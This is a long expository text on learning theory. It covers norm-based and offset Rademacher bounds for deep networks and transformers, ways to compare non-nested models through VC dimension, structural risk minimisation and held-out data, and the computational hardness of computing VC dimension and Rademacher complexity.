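The proof applies the exponential argument to one group of layers at a time. The spectral norms limit the outputs between groups, so the sums there vary less than the Frobenius norms alone would allow. This permits a larger λ, which reduces how much each doubling adds to the bound.

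If every spectral limit is half the Frobenius limit, the q's add up to less than 2, and the depth factor never exceeds 21.3. The older factor, 1 + √(2L ln 2), is smaller up to 294 layers, so the gain is mostly theoretical. If every matrix can have rank 1 at its full Frobenius limit, all the q's are 1 and the depth factor again grows as √L.

The outputs in this example also shrink quickly with depth, to at most BR/2^L, which is less than a millionth of BR for 20 layers. The margins cannot be larger than the outputs, and the margin bound divides the complexity by the margin, so the exponential dependence on depth comes back. In a very deep network, both B and the outputs can stay moderate only if nearly all the matrices are close to rank 1.

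### Rescaling and widening

As in linear models, limiting the norms does not change the VC dimension, but the norm bound shrinks in proportion to the limit. Scaling down a given classifier's weights does not improve its guarantee, because dividing one weight matrix by 10 also divides the margins by 10. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing another by 10 changes neither the function nor the product of the norms.

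Widening the hidden layers has the opposite effect if the Frobenius norms stay fixed. In the ten-layer network above, going from 100 to 1,000 units per hidden layer raises the number of weights from 90,100 to 8,101,000. The upper bound on the VC dimension, of order WL log W, grows more than a hundredfold, but the norm bound stays the same. However, a matrix between two hidden layers now has 100 times as many entries, so its typical entry must be ten times smaller to keep the norm fixed. If the typical weight stays the same size, the product of the norms grows by a factor of a billion.

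The choice of norm also matters. Suppose we limit only the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights. We can replace a hidden unit with 100 copies and give each copy 1/100 of the original outgoing weight. The function is the same, but the next unit's weights from these copies have only a tenth of the original length. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that with enough hidden units, networks under such a limit can shatter any number of points, however small the limit is. Limiting the Frobenius norm prevents this because that norm includes the incoming weights of all 100 copies, which makes the norm of their layer ten times larger.

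### Offset Rademacher complexity

The norm bounds above shrink no faster than 1/√n. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for a rate of 1/n with a variant called offset Rademacher complexity. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, introduced it for regression. It subtracts a penalty for large values from the correlation with the coin flips:

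average over signs of [ max over f of (1/n) · Σ ( σᵢf(xᵢ) − β·f(xᵢ)² ) ]

Here β is a positive constant, and f is the difference between a function and the best one in the class, or between their losses. When f takes values of size c, its correlation with random signs is typically about c/√n, and the penalty is βc². The correlation minus the penalty is largest at c = 1/(2β√n), where it equals 1/(4βn).

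For linear functions with no limit on the weights, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is infinite, but the offset version is d/(4βn) if the sample's inputs span all d dimensions, so it is proportional to the parameter count. For N lists of outputs, the offset complexity is at most ln N/(2βn), while Massart's lemma bounds the ordinary complexity by √(2 ln N / n). The proof is the same as for Massart's lemma, except that setting λ = 2β makes the penalty cancel the term that depends on the size of the outputs.

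The penalty comes from the shape of the squared loss. In a convex class, the empirical risk of any function exceeds that of the best fit f̂ by at least the mean squared difference between their predictions. Networks of a fixed size usually do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks may require a larger network. For such classes, Liang and colleagues add a second step that searches all weighted averages of f̂ with another function in the class, which restores the inequality with a constant of 1/18.

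### Bounds for transformers

Li and colleagues instead analyse plain empirical risk minimisation. They cover transformers with a single attention mechanism (a *head*), with several heads in one layer, and with several layers. The multi-layer version normalises each layer's output and has no skip connections, which in most transformers carry a layer's input past it. The basic results assume bounded inputs and targets, weight matrices with limited spectral norms and a Lipschitz loss. Up to constants, the bound on the expected excess risk over the best function in the class is

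M · (1 + ln N(δ)) / n + δ

for any δ > 0, where N(δ) is the covering number and M limits the excess loss on a single example. In the one-layer bounds, M grows with the product of the norms and the number of heads. With several layers, normalisation makes M depend only on the output weights and the size of the target. If ln N(δ) grows like ln(1/δ), setting δ = 1/n gives a rate of 1/n up to a logarithm.

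The proof treats the excess loss as never negative, which is correct if the best function makes no errors. With noisy labels, the excess loss can be negative because a worse function can fit some examples better than the best one does. The √(D/n) lower bound for noisy classification also applies to the absolute loss, so a 1/n rate cannot hold for every distribution. That rate requires noise-free labels or something like the Bernstein condition, which the offset method was meant to avoid.

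The way the covering number is bounded also affects the dependence on n. In the rank-based version, ln N(δ) grows with the sum of the ranks of the weight matrices times ln(1/δ). The norms appear only inside the logarithm, so a factor of 2 per layer adds L·ln 2 to it instead of multiplying the bound by 2^L. But this version assumes a covering bound whose constant must grow with layer width. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 has 19,900 independently adjustable numbers, and for small δ the logarithm of its covering number is proportional to that count. The result is again a parameter count, though much lower than the matrix's million entries.

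The norm-based version limits the sum of the absolute values of each matrix's entries. The covering lemma then gives ln N(δ) ≤ K/δ², where K depends on the norms and contains a product over the layers. The published theorems use ln(K/δ²) instead, which takes the logarithm twice. With K/δ², the best δ gives a rate of n^(−1/3). Dudley's integral gives a faster rate for the same covering numbers, 1/√n up to a logarithm. Therefore, only the rank version gives the 1/n rate.

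Neither version contains the sequence length T explicitly, but the one-layer bounds grow with the spectral norm of the whole input matrix, which can be √T times the norm of a single token's vector.

Li and colleagues extend the results to unbounded inputs by cutting off very large ones. For sub-Gaussian inputs, whose extremes are about as rare as under a normal distribution, they report a rate of about √(ln n)/n. If the probability of an input larger than x falls only like x^(−a) for some a > 2, they use a loss that limits the influence of outliers and report a rate of n^(−(a−2)/(a−1)), which is 1/√n when a = 3. These rates depend on the same assumptions about noise and covering numbers.

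Other Rademacher bounds for transformers depend explicitly on the parameter count. He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, study a one-layer transformer that receives example pairs in its prompt and must continue the linear pattern. They cover the space of parameter values directly, so their bound grows like √(W/n) for W parameters and n training prompts. The bound also shrinks as the prompts get longer, but only under the assumption that models with similar effective linear weights have similar parameters. This assumption cannot hold here, because the model has more parameters than the linear function it approximates. Making the positional encoding trainable adds a term of order √(d/n) for d inputs, regardless of prompt length, and the trainable encoding consistently widened the generalisation gap in their simulations.

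## How can models that are not nested be compared?

The likelihood-ratio test, the classical tool for comparing two probability models, works only if one model contains the other. For example, with normally distributed noise, the parabola a + bx + cx² contains the straight line a + bx, so it always reaches at least as high a likelihood. If the line is the true model, the fitted c differs from zero only by chance, and in large samples twice the gain in log-likelihood behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. This square exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of samples, so a value above 3.84 is evidence for the parabola. With r extra parameters, twice the gain behaves like a sum of r independent squares of this kind.

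This reasoning fails for the line and the exponential curve a·e^(bx). No setting of the exponential's parameters gives a sloping line, so there is no extra parameter whose true value is zero. The difference in parameter counts is also zero. The gain in fit can be negative, and its distribution depends on how closely the best exponential approximates the true line. AIC and BIC can rank the two models, but each applies the same penalty to both.

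The VC dimension, the pseudo-dimension and Rademacher complexity each assign a number to a class without reference to any other class, so each can be used to compare any two classes.

### Polynomials and sinusoids

Cubic polynomials and sinusoids each define a class of yes/no functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The first class has four parameters and assigns the label + where the polynomial is positive. The second has two parameters and contains the functions sign(sin(ωx + φ)), with any phase φ and any frequency ω between 0 and Ω.

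The VC dimension of the cubics is 4, the number of their coefficients. A cubic changes sign at most three times, and we can place the changes anywhere.

The zeros of a sinusoid lie π/ω apart, so at most Ω/π + 1 of them fit in the interval. Alternating labels on m points need m − 1 sign changes, so the VC dimension is at most Ω/π + 2. For Ω = 100π, this bound is 102.

The true dimension is much smaller, because a sinusoid's sign changes are evenly spaced. The label at a point x changes only when ωx + φ crosses a multiple of π. For each point, these crossings form at most 102 parallel lines in the plane of pairs (ω, φ), with φ between 0 and 2π. With m points there are at most N = 102m lines, which cut the plane into at most N(N + 1)/2 + 1 regions, and the labels stay the same within a region. For 22 points, there are at most about 2.5 million regions, fewer than the 2²² ≈ 4.2 million labellings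 needed to shatter the points. The VC dimension is therefore at most 21.

The dimension is also at least 7. Let ω = π(K + ½), where K is a whole number from 0 to 63. The signs at the points 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/32 then give the six binary digits of K. A tiny positive phase gives the point 0 the label +, and adding π to the phase reverses all seven labels. In general, the dimension grows logarithmically with Ω.

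Neither class contains the other, because a cubic can have unevenly spaced sign changes and a sinusoid can have more than three sign changes. The cubics are richer by parameter count, but the sinusoids are richer by VC dimension. If the classes are compared by number of labellings, the answer depends on the sample size. The last two columns of this table give bounds on the Rademacher complexity from Massart's lemma.

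| Sample size n | Labellings by cubics | Labellings by sinusoids, at most | Complexity of cubics, at most | Complexity of sinusoids, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 0.026 | 0.025 |

The number of labellings grows like n³ for the cubics and at most like n² for the sinusoids, so the cubics are the richer class in large samples. The VC dimension does not reflect this because it depends only on where the growth function first falls below 2ⁿ. At n = 10,000, the VC bound adds 18.3 percentage points to a cubic's training error and at least 23 points to a sinusoid's, while a bound based on the number of labellings adds almost the same amount to both.

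### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik developed, uses measures of complexity to choose between classes. For each class Fⱼ on a list, it takes the function f̂ⱼ with the lowest empirical risk and adds to that risk a penalty pⱼ for the complexity of the class. It then chooses the class with the smallest sum.

The guarantee for this method is an oracle inequality. Suppose that in every class on the list, risk and empirical risk differ by at most pⱼ for all functions. Let f̂ be the function the method chooses, from class F_c, and let f*ⱼ be the function with the lowest risk in Fⱼ. Then for every j,

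R(f̂) ≤ Remp(f̂) + p_c ≤ Remp(f̂ⱼ) + pⱼ ≤ Remp(f*ⱼ) + pⱼ ≤ R(f*ⱼ) + 2pⱼ

The first and last steps use the assumption about the penalties. The second holds because the method chose the smallest sum, and the third because f̂ⱼ has the lowest empirical risk in its class. Since j can be any class,

R(f̂) ≤ min over j of [ R(f*ⱼ) + 2pⱼ ]

This is as good as the guarantee for someone who knew in advance which class had the best balance of risk and penalty (the "oracle"). The proof compares functions in different classes only through their sums of risk and penalty, so the classes need not be nested and can be, for example, cubics, sinusoids and decision trees.

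In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi prove a version for the average risk in which the penalty appears only once. The second pⱼ accounts for the chance that f*ⱼ does badly on the sample. It is not needed here because f*ⱼ does not depend on the sample, so its empirical risk equals its risk on average. Their version also works with any reliable estimate of the risk of f̂ⱼ. The penalty is then that estimate minus the training error, plus a small term for the length of the list.

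Bartlett and colleagues give a sharper oracle inequality for cases where the error falls faster than 1/√n. They state it for ordered classes, in which each class contains the one before and has a larger penalty. The order matters because fast rates come from comparing each function with the best one in its own class. When one class contains another, it contains the best functions of both, so its bounds cover the difference between those two functions.

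When models are not nested, there may not be a single class that contains both functions. Suppose that each function has a risk of 10% but they make errors on different inputs. With n = 10,000, the difference between their training errors has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. A penalty of D/n with D = 4 is only 0.04 percentage points, which is so much smaller that chance would decide between the two classes.

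Some selection methods need an ordered list of models. Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, choose the regression model whose VC dimension is closest to an estimate from the data. When the models are not nested, they build a nested list by adding predictors one at a time, for instance in order of correlation.

### The cost of a longer list

The oracle inequality requires all the penalties to be valid at once. With M classes, allowing each penalty a failure probability of δ/M is enough. The confidence term in the Rademacher bound then grows with the number of classes in the same way that the finite-class bound grows with the number of functions. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the term rises from 3.9 percentage points for one class to 6.2 for a hundred.

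The list of classes can be infinite if later classes get smaller shares of δ. For example, if the j-th class gets δ/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to δ. At n = 10,000, the confidence term is then 1.4 percentage points for the first class and 2.9 for the thousandth. *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification* (Fromont, 2006) allows any such weights if they are fixed in advance, and also does not require nesting.

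Another option is to merge the classes and treat their union as one class. If each of M classes has VC dimension at most D, the union has dimension at most

4D + 10 ln M

as Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The proof again counts labellings. If the union shatters m points, with m ≥ D, its classes together produce 2^m labellings, and each produces at most (em/D)^D. Taking logarithms gives

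m·ln 2 ≤ ln M + D·ln(em/D)

The last term is at most m/4 + D·ln 4, because the logarithm lies below its tangent lines. Solving for m gives a limit of about 3.2D + 2.3 ln M, with slightly better constants than the published ones.

Aaronson and colleagues apply the result to classifiers that depend on only a few inputs. There are 8.3 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 inputs out of 1,000. For each choice, linear classifiers without a constant term have VC dimension 5. The union of these classes has VC dimension at most 317 by the published formula and at most 84 by the sharper one, compared with 1,000 for linear classifiers that use every input.

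The VC dimension of a union of non-nested classes can be much lower than the published upper bound. Fromont considers step functions on the numbers 1 to 64, where each class has four pieces with fixed boundaries and a free label on each piece. There are 39,711 ways to place the boundaries, and classes with different boundaries are not nested. The published formula gives an upper bound of 121 for the dimension of their union. But every function in the union changes label at most three times, so the dimension is 4, the same as for each class alone.

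Rademacher complexity has a matching rule. For classes with outputs between −1 and 1,

Rad(union, S) ≤ (largest Rad(Fⱼ, S)) + √(2 ln M / n)

Reversing one coin flip changes a class's best correlation by at most 2/n, so each class's best correlation stays close to its average. The argument behind Massart's lemma then bounds how far the largest of M such correlations can exceed the largest average. At n = 10,000, the extra term is 0.03 for a hundred classes and 0.053 for a million. If every class contains a single function, the rule reduces to Massart's lemma.

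The disadvantage of merging is that every function receives the complexity penalty of the richest class on the list. In structural risk minimisation, the penalty for a simple function depends only on its own class and that class's place on the list.

### Testing the penalties

A penalty can be far too large to give a useful guarantee and still select a good model, because adding the same amount to every model's penalty does not change which model is chosen. In *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011) call the bounds from Rademacher complexity reliable but not tight, and still recommend a tightened version for choosing classifiers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a penalty selects models.

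In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) used a problem in which they could find the exact function with the lowest training error. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the k-th class contains all functions that change label at most k times, which are the same labellings that polynomials of degree k produce. The true function alternates labels across 100 equal intervals, and noise reverses 20% of the training labels. The classes are nested, but the experiments still test whether a penalty has the right size and shape.

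They compared three methods:

- The VC penalty adds (k/n)·(1 + √(1 + n·Remp/k)) to the training error. This is Vapnik's penalty without its logarithmic factor.
- Minimum description length chooses the function for which the label changes and the remaining training errors together take the fewest bits to write down.
- The held-out method trains on 90% of the data and chooses the function with the fewest errors on the other 10%.

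Kearns and colleagues dropped the logarithm because the original penalty was not competitive. At n = 2,000, k = 100 and a training error of 20%, the original penalty adds 55 percentage points, so a model that always predicts the same label, with an error of about 50% and no penalty, would be selected instead. The simplified penalty adds 16 points, but it no longer has a guarantee.

Minimum description length had the lowest error up to almost 1,000 examples, and the VC penalty was best from there to about 2,500. Beyond that, the two penalties and the held-out method performed similarly. The held-out method was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty.

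The VC penalty chose too few intervals in small samples, about 40 at n = 500. Minimum description length chose too many and fitted all the noise, using about 650 intervals at n = 2,000. With 40% noise, it still fitted all the noise at 15,000 examples. Halving the VC penalty lowered the error in small samples but led to too many intervals in larger ones.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that this weakness extends beyond these two penalties to any rule whose score depends only on the training error and k/n, and increases with both. For each such rule and every n, there are two learning problems such that the rule has a risk well above the best available on at least one of them.

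In one problem, every true label is −, and noise flips some of the training labels. The best choice is k = 0, but adding intervals keeps reducing the training error, which reaches zero before k = n/2. In the other problem, the label is the parity (whether the number of ones is odd) of the first n/2 bits of the input. Parities of fewer bits predict no better than guessing, so the best choice is k = n/2.

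Suppose the rule chooses n/2 in the parity problem. In the noise problem, the training error at n/2 is also zero, so the score there is the same. With suitable noise levels, the training error for small k is at least as high in the noise problem as in the parity problem, so those scores are no better. The rule therefore cannot choose a small k in the noise problem. The held-out method succeeds on both problems. Kearns and colleagues concede that both problems have to be tuned to n and that parity is an unusual learning problem.

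Bartlett and Mendelson cite this work as evidence against fixed penalties. The theorem does not apply to Rademacher penalties, because they can differ between two classes with the same VC dimension.

In *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, Lozano repeated the interval experiment with a Rademacher penalty computed from a single draw of the random signs. The Rademacher penalty had a lower error than the VC penalty up to about 1,300 examples and almost the same error from there up to 2,000, the largest sample tested. It matched the held-out method up to 900 examples and did better beyond that. At n = 1,000, the Rademacher penalty already led to models with about 100 intervals, while the VC penalty led to models with fewer.

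On a line, the labellings available with k changes depend only on the order of the points, so every continuous input distribution gives the same Rademacher complexity. Lozano attributes the penalty's advantage to its adapting to the input distribution, but that cannot be the main reason here. The experiment does support measuring the class's ability to fit noise directly, instead of inferring it from k/n with a general formula.

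The penalty that performed best was also smaller than the theory requires. The symmetrisation argument multiplies the Rademacher complexity of the losses by 2, but Lozano multiplied it by 1. Fromont's experiments also suggest a factor of about 1.

Fromont compared Rademacher penalties with versions that replace the random signs with other random weights, as in the bootstrap, which resamples the data. In one set of simulations, with the numbers 1 to 256 as inputs, a bootstrap penalty with gamma-distributed weights had the lowest risk when the true function had four pieces. With 64 pieces, the Rademacher penalty was better below 1,500 examples and the gamma version was better above that. The best choice of data-dependent penalty thus depends on the unknown function, as it does for fixed penalties.

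### Holding out data

With enough data, a held-out set is usually the simplest way to compare non-nested models. Training leaves M functions, one from each class, and none of them depends on the held-out examples. The bound for a finite class therefore applies to them, with n as the number of held-out examples, however complex the original classes are. To choose between the best cubic and the best sinusoid with 10,000 examples, we could train on 9,000 and hold out 1,000. At δ = 0.05, the bound adds 4.3 percentage points to the held-out error. The VC bound adds 18.3 points to the training error for the cubics alone, even with all 10,000 examples.

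Kearns and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a fraction γ of the data is held out, the selected function's risk is at most what any other selection method would reach with the remaining (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). The other method must choose from the same trained functions, whose number can grow at most polynomially with n.

Holding out data leaves less for training, which can be a serious loss if the risk falls suddenly at a certain sample size. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 1,000 bits, without noise. Each example gives one linear equation for the subset, so 1,050 random examples almost certainly determine it. Holding out 10% leaves 945 equations for 1,000 unknowns. Many parities fit this training data perfectly, and all but one of them are no better than guessing on new inputs. If the risk falls smoothly with n, as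 in the interval problem, losing a tenth of the data matters little.

Cross-validation with several splits uses every example for training in some splits. Kearns and colleagues expected it to work at least as well in many problems, but could not extend their proof to it because the test sets are no longer independent.

A held-out set also measures only the functions that training has already produced. We cannot use it to predict, before training, how many examples a class will need, but we can use the VC dimension to do this for the worst case. A low held-out error does not show why the function generalises, or whether another function with the same training error would do as well. The guarantee also assumes that the M candidates do not depend on the held-out examples. If someone designs new models after seeing the held-out errors and tests them on the same examples, the bound no longer applies,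 even if M includes every model they tried.

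## How hard is each measure to compute?

To use a complexity bound, we need a number for the complexity of the class. Short proofs give the exact VC dimension of rectangles and linear classifiers, but finding it for slightly more complicated classes can take a whole research paper. In *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025) study classifiers that label a point in the plane positive if it lies on at least one of a few adjustable lines. The VC dimension is 2 for one line, and they prove that it is 5 for two lines and 9 for three.

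For two lines, the argument that the class shatters some set of five points is still short. Let A, B and C lie on one line, and let D and E lie off it so that no other three points line up. If a selection contains A, B and C, their common line covers them, and a second line covers whichever of D and E are also selected. Any other selection has at most two points from each group, so two lines can cover it with at most one point of each group per line.

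Unions of two lines cannot shatter six points. Shattering would require two lines that together contain all six. No line can contain four of the points, because two lines that pick out three of those four must include one that passes through two of them, and that line contains all four. Each of the two lines therefore contains exactly three points, say A, B, C and D, E, F. Suppose F is labelled − and the others +. One of the two lines that pick out the five positive points must contain three of them, and only the line through A, B and C does. The other line must then contain D and E, so it also contains F, which is labelled −.

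The general problem for unions of shapes dates from 1989, and Eleftheriou and colleagues describe it as open. A computer could do such work only if given a finite description of the class, and how hard the computation is depends on the kind of description.

### Classes written out as a table

Suppose we write the labels of a finite class in a table, with one row per function and one column per point. The class shatters k points if their columns contain all 2^k patterns of labels. This takes at least 2^k rows, so 1,000 functions can shatter at most nine points. A brute-force search checks every set of nine columns, then every set of eight, and so on until it finds one that the class shatters.

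| Functions and points (N of each) | Largest possible dimension | Sets of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 9 | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1.6 × 10⁴² |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 8.2 × 10⁹⁶ |

Checking all sets of nine for N = 1,000 would take about 84,000 years at a billion sets per second. A program can save time by building up from small sets, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets. This helps with many tables, but not with the worst ones.

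The number of sets grows roughly like N^(log₂ N), a rate called *quasi-polynomial*. This is faster than any polynomial because the exponent keeps rising, but much slower than exponential growth. Doubling N from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the number of sets by about 100,000, while it multiplies N³ by 8 and 2^N by about 10³⁰¹.

The problem therefore falls between the usual categories of easy and hard. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A solution to an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest in NP, can be about as long as the input, but a solution to the VC problem is much shorter. Naming nine of 1,000 columns takes 90 bits, although the table has a million entries. In general, a solution takes about (log₂ N)² bits. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis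 defined the class LOGNP for problems of this kind and proved that deciding whether the VC dimension is at least k is LOGNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in LOGNP.

Shinohara (1993), in *Complexity of Computing Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, relates the problem to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For the table above, the formula has one variable for each of the 90 bits, and it is true if all 512 patterns occur in the nine columns that the bits encode. Shinohara also converts formulas into tables. A formula made up of m conditions, called clauses, with at most a constant times (log m)² variables, becomes a table whose VC dimension is 2 log₂ m if some choice of values satisfies all the clauses, and smaller otherwise. A fast method for computing the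 VC dimension would therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

The VC problem is probably not NP-complete, because if it were, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. It probably has no polynomial algorithm either. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to log N, as it does for brute force. ETH is the unproved hypothesis that satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of variables, even when each clause involves only three variables.

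### Approximate answers

*Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) proved that even approximating the VC dimension within a factor slightly below 2 takes almost as long as brute force, assuming a version of ETH that covers randomised algorithms. This matters because the VC dimension determines the required sample size only up to a constant factor, so an approximation would often be enough.

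Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, showed that if Gap-ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the VC dimension within any constant factor, or even within a factor that grows more slowly than log N. Gap-ETH is a stronger hypothesis than ETH. It states that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every choice of values violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. The result is essentially the best possible, because a nonzero VC dimension lies between 1 and log₂ N, so always answering 1 is already within a factor of log₂ N.

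The proof starts from a graph that connects points to functions. A *biclique* is a set of points and a set of functions in which every point is connected to every function. Under Gap-ETH, it is hard to distinguish graphs that contain a large biclique, with t points and 2^t functions, from graphs that lack even much smaller bicliques of this form.

The graph becomes a table with + for each connection and − elsewhere. If the class shatters 2t points, then for any t of them and each of the 2^t labellings of the other t, some function produces that labelling and gives + to all t chosen points. These 2^t functions form a biclique with the chosen points, so a graph without such a biclique gives a class with VC dimension below 2t.

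A large biclique alone does not guarantee a large dimension. It appears in the table as a solid block of + labels, so its functions all agree on its points and shatter none of them. Manurangsi therefore changes each + to − with probability 1/2. The block then contains 2^t random labellings of t points, more than enough to shatter half of the points. For t = 20, each of the 1,024 patterns on ten of the points occurs about 1,024 times. The change only removes + labels, so it cannot create new bicliques.

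If the graph contains a biclique with t = 40, the class has a dimension of at least 20 with high probability. If it contains no biclique with t = 5, the dimension is at most 9. An algorithm that estimates the dimension to within a factor of 2 could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart.

### Tables with special structure

Hardness results concern the worst tables of a given size. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues looked for properties that make a table's VC dimension easier to compute in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (2025).

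The VC dimension is easier to compute when there is a limit on how many points each function labels +. If a class shatters a set, some function labels every point in the set +, so it is enough to check the subsets of each function's positive points. With at most 20 positive points per function, there are at most 2²⁰ subsets to check for each. For 1,000 functions, that is about a billion sets instead of 2.7 × 10²¹.

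The VC dimension is also easier to approximate if at most Δ functions label any one point +, for some small Δ. Foucaud and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that finds a shattered set at most one point smaller than the largest. Suppose the largest shattered set contains a point x. The functions that label x + shatter the rest of the set, and there are at most Δ of them. If each of these functions gives two points the same label, we need to keep only one of the two, so at most 2^Δ points remain to search. We can repeat this search for every x and keep the largest shattered set we find.

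Their third algorithm suits tables whose graph of points and functions resembles a tree. It takes 2^(O(w log w)) steps per vertex of the graph, where w is the graph's *treewidth*, a measure of how far it is from being a tree.

The VC dimension is not easier to compute when a few points include at least one positive point of every function. Adding a single point that all functions label + reduces the number of points needed to 1 without changing the VC dimension. A small VC dimension doesn't make the computation easy either. Rodney Downey, Patricia Evans and Michael Fellows showed that, under standard assumptions, the exponent in the time needed to find k shattered points has to grow with k. When a table has far more functions than points, testing all 2^P subsets of its P points is faster than the N^(log₂ N) search, and Foucaud and colleagues prove that this is essentially optimal under ETH.

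### Classes described by a circuit

Many classes are far too large to list in a table. For example, a *monomial* is a rule such as "input 3 is yes and input 7 is no". For each input, a monomial can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, so 100 inputs allow 3¹⁰⁰ monomials, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Schafer (1996), in *Deciding the Vapnik-Cervonenkis dimension is Σ3 p-complete*, therefore describes a class by a circuit C(i, x) that computes the label function i gives to input x.

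The VC dimension is at least k if

*there is* a set of k inputs such that, *for every* labelling of these inputs, *there is* a function that produces it.

If the class is given as a table, only choosing the set of k points requires a long search, because reading their k columns shows whether every labelling appears. If the class is given as a circuit, checking a set can also take a long search, both through its labellings and through the functions that might produce each one. For example, if function numbers have 100 bits, k can be as large as 100. A set of that size has 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, and we may have to search through 2¹⁰⁰ functions for each of them.

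The *polynomial hierarchy* classifies problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. NP problems need only one "there is", so they are on the first level. The VC problem needs three alternating phrases, so it is on the third. Schafer proved that it is complete for this level, which means it is as hard as any problem there. Even a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly would probably not solve it quickly. Manurangsi reports that Elchanan Mossel and Christopher Umans later showed that approximating the dimension to within any factor below 2 is also hard for the third level.

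Even deciding whether the VC dimension is 0 is NP-hard, because it can require deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. For any such formula, we can build a class of two functions on its possible inputs. One always outputs −, and the other outputs + exactly when the input makes the formula true. If no input does, the functions are identical and the dimension is 0. Otherwise, they disagree on some input and the dimension is 1.

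These results rule out a fast method that works for every circuit, but particular classes can still be easy. For monomials over 100 yes/no variables, there are 100 examples that have a single no, each in a different position. A rule that requires a yes in certain positions rejects exactly the examples whose no is in one of them, so the class shatters all 100. The number of rules limits the VC dimension to 158, so this short argument places it between 100 and 158.

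### The pseudo-dimension

Computing the pseudo-dimension is at least as hard as computing the VC dimension, because the two are equal for classes with yes/no outputs.

Comparing each value with a threshold turns a table of numbers into a table of yes/no answers. With 1,000 functions, at most 999 thresholds at each point split the functions in different ways, so 1,000 points produce up to 999,000 columns. The pseudo-dimension is still at most nine, but a brute-force search may have to check up to about 2.6 × 10⁴⁸ combinations of points and thresholds.

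For infinite classes, people derive upper bounds by hand. *Learning-Augmented k-means Clustering* (2021) uses a common method to analyze learned predictions that help a clustering algorithm. It takes the VC dimension of the regions under the functions' graphs and bounds it in terms of the number of steps needed to compute a function, as in Goldberg and Jerrum's bound for algorithms. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may be loose. For a union of ten disks, a similar upper bound was 525, while the best simple lower bound was 30. Without a matching lower bound, we cannot tell how much of an upper bound is due to the complexity of the class and how much is due to a loose proof.

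### Estimating Rademacher complexity by simulation

Rademacher complexity is an average over random signs, so we can estimate it by drawing signs, finding the highest correlation the class achieves with them, and averaging over several draws. This estimate is called a *Monte Carlo Rademacher average*.

One sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate Radₙ(F) if the sample is large. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, replacing one example and its sign changes the highest correlation by at most 2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the highest correlation for a single draw then differs from Radₙ(F) by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). Bartlett and Mendelson prove this for their own version of the definition. With n = 10,000, a single draw is within 0.027 of Radₙ(F) with 95% confidence.

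More draws give a better estimate of Rad(F, S), the empirical complexity for the sample S. With t draws, the probability that Rad(F, S) exceeds the estimate by ε or more is at most exp(−tnε²/2). For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, Rad(F, S) exceeds the estimate by at most about 0.077 with one draw, 0.024 with ten and 0.008 with a hundred.

*Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (Pellegrina, 2021) improves on this standard bound for functions with small outputs. If a function outputs 1 on 1% of the sample and 0 elsewhere, its correlation with random signs varies a tenth as much as it would if every output were ±1. The new bounds use the largest mean square output in the class, which can be computed from the data, so classes of functions with small outputs need fewer draws.

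### The cost of each draw

Estimating Rademacher complexity by simulation requires finding, for each draw, the function that best fits a set of random labels. *Introduction to Machine Learning* describes the simulation as computationally intensive for this reason, and the amount of computation varies enormously between function classes.

For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, the highest correlation is B/n times the length of Σ σᵢxᵢ. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 inputs each, computing this takes about ten million additions. If B instead limits the sum of the absolute weights, the largest absolute entry of Σ σᵢxᵢ replaces its length in the formula. For weighted votes, convex-hull invariance reduces the problem to finding the best single voter. If the voters are decision stumps on a line, we can find the best one by sorting the points and scanning them once.

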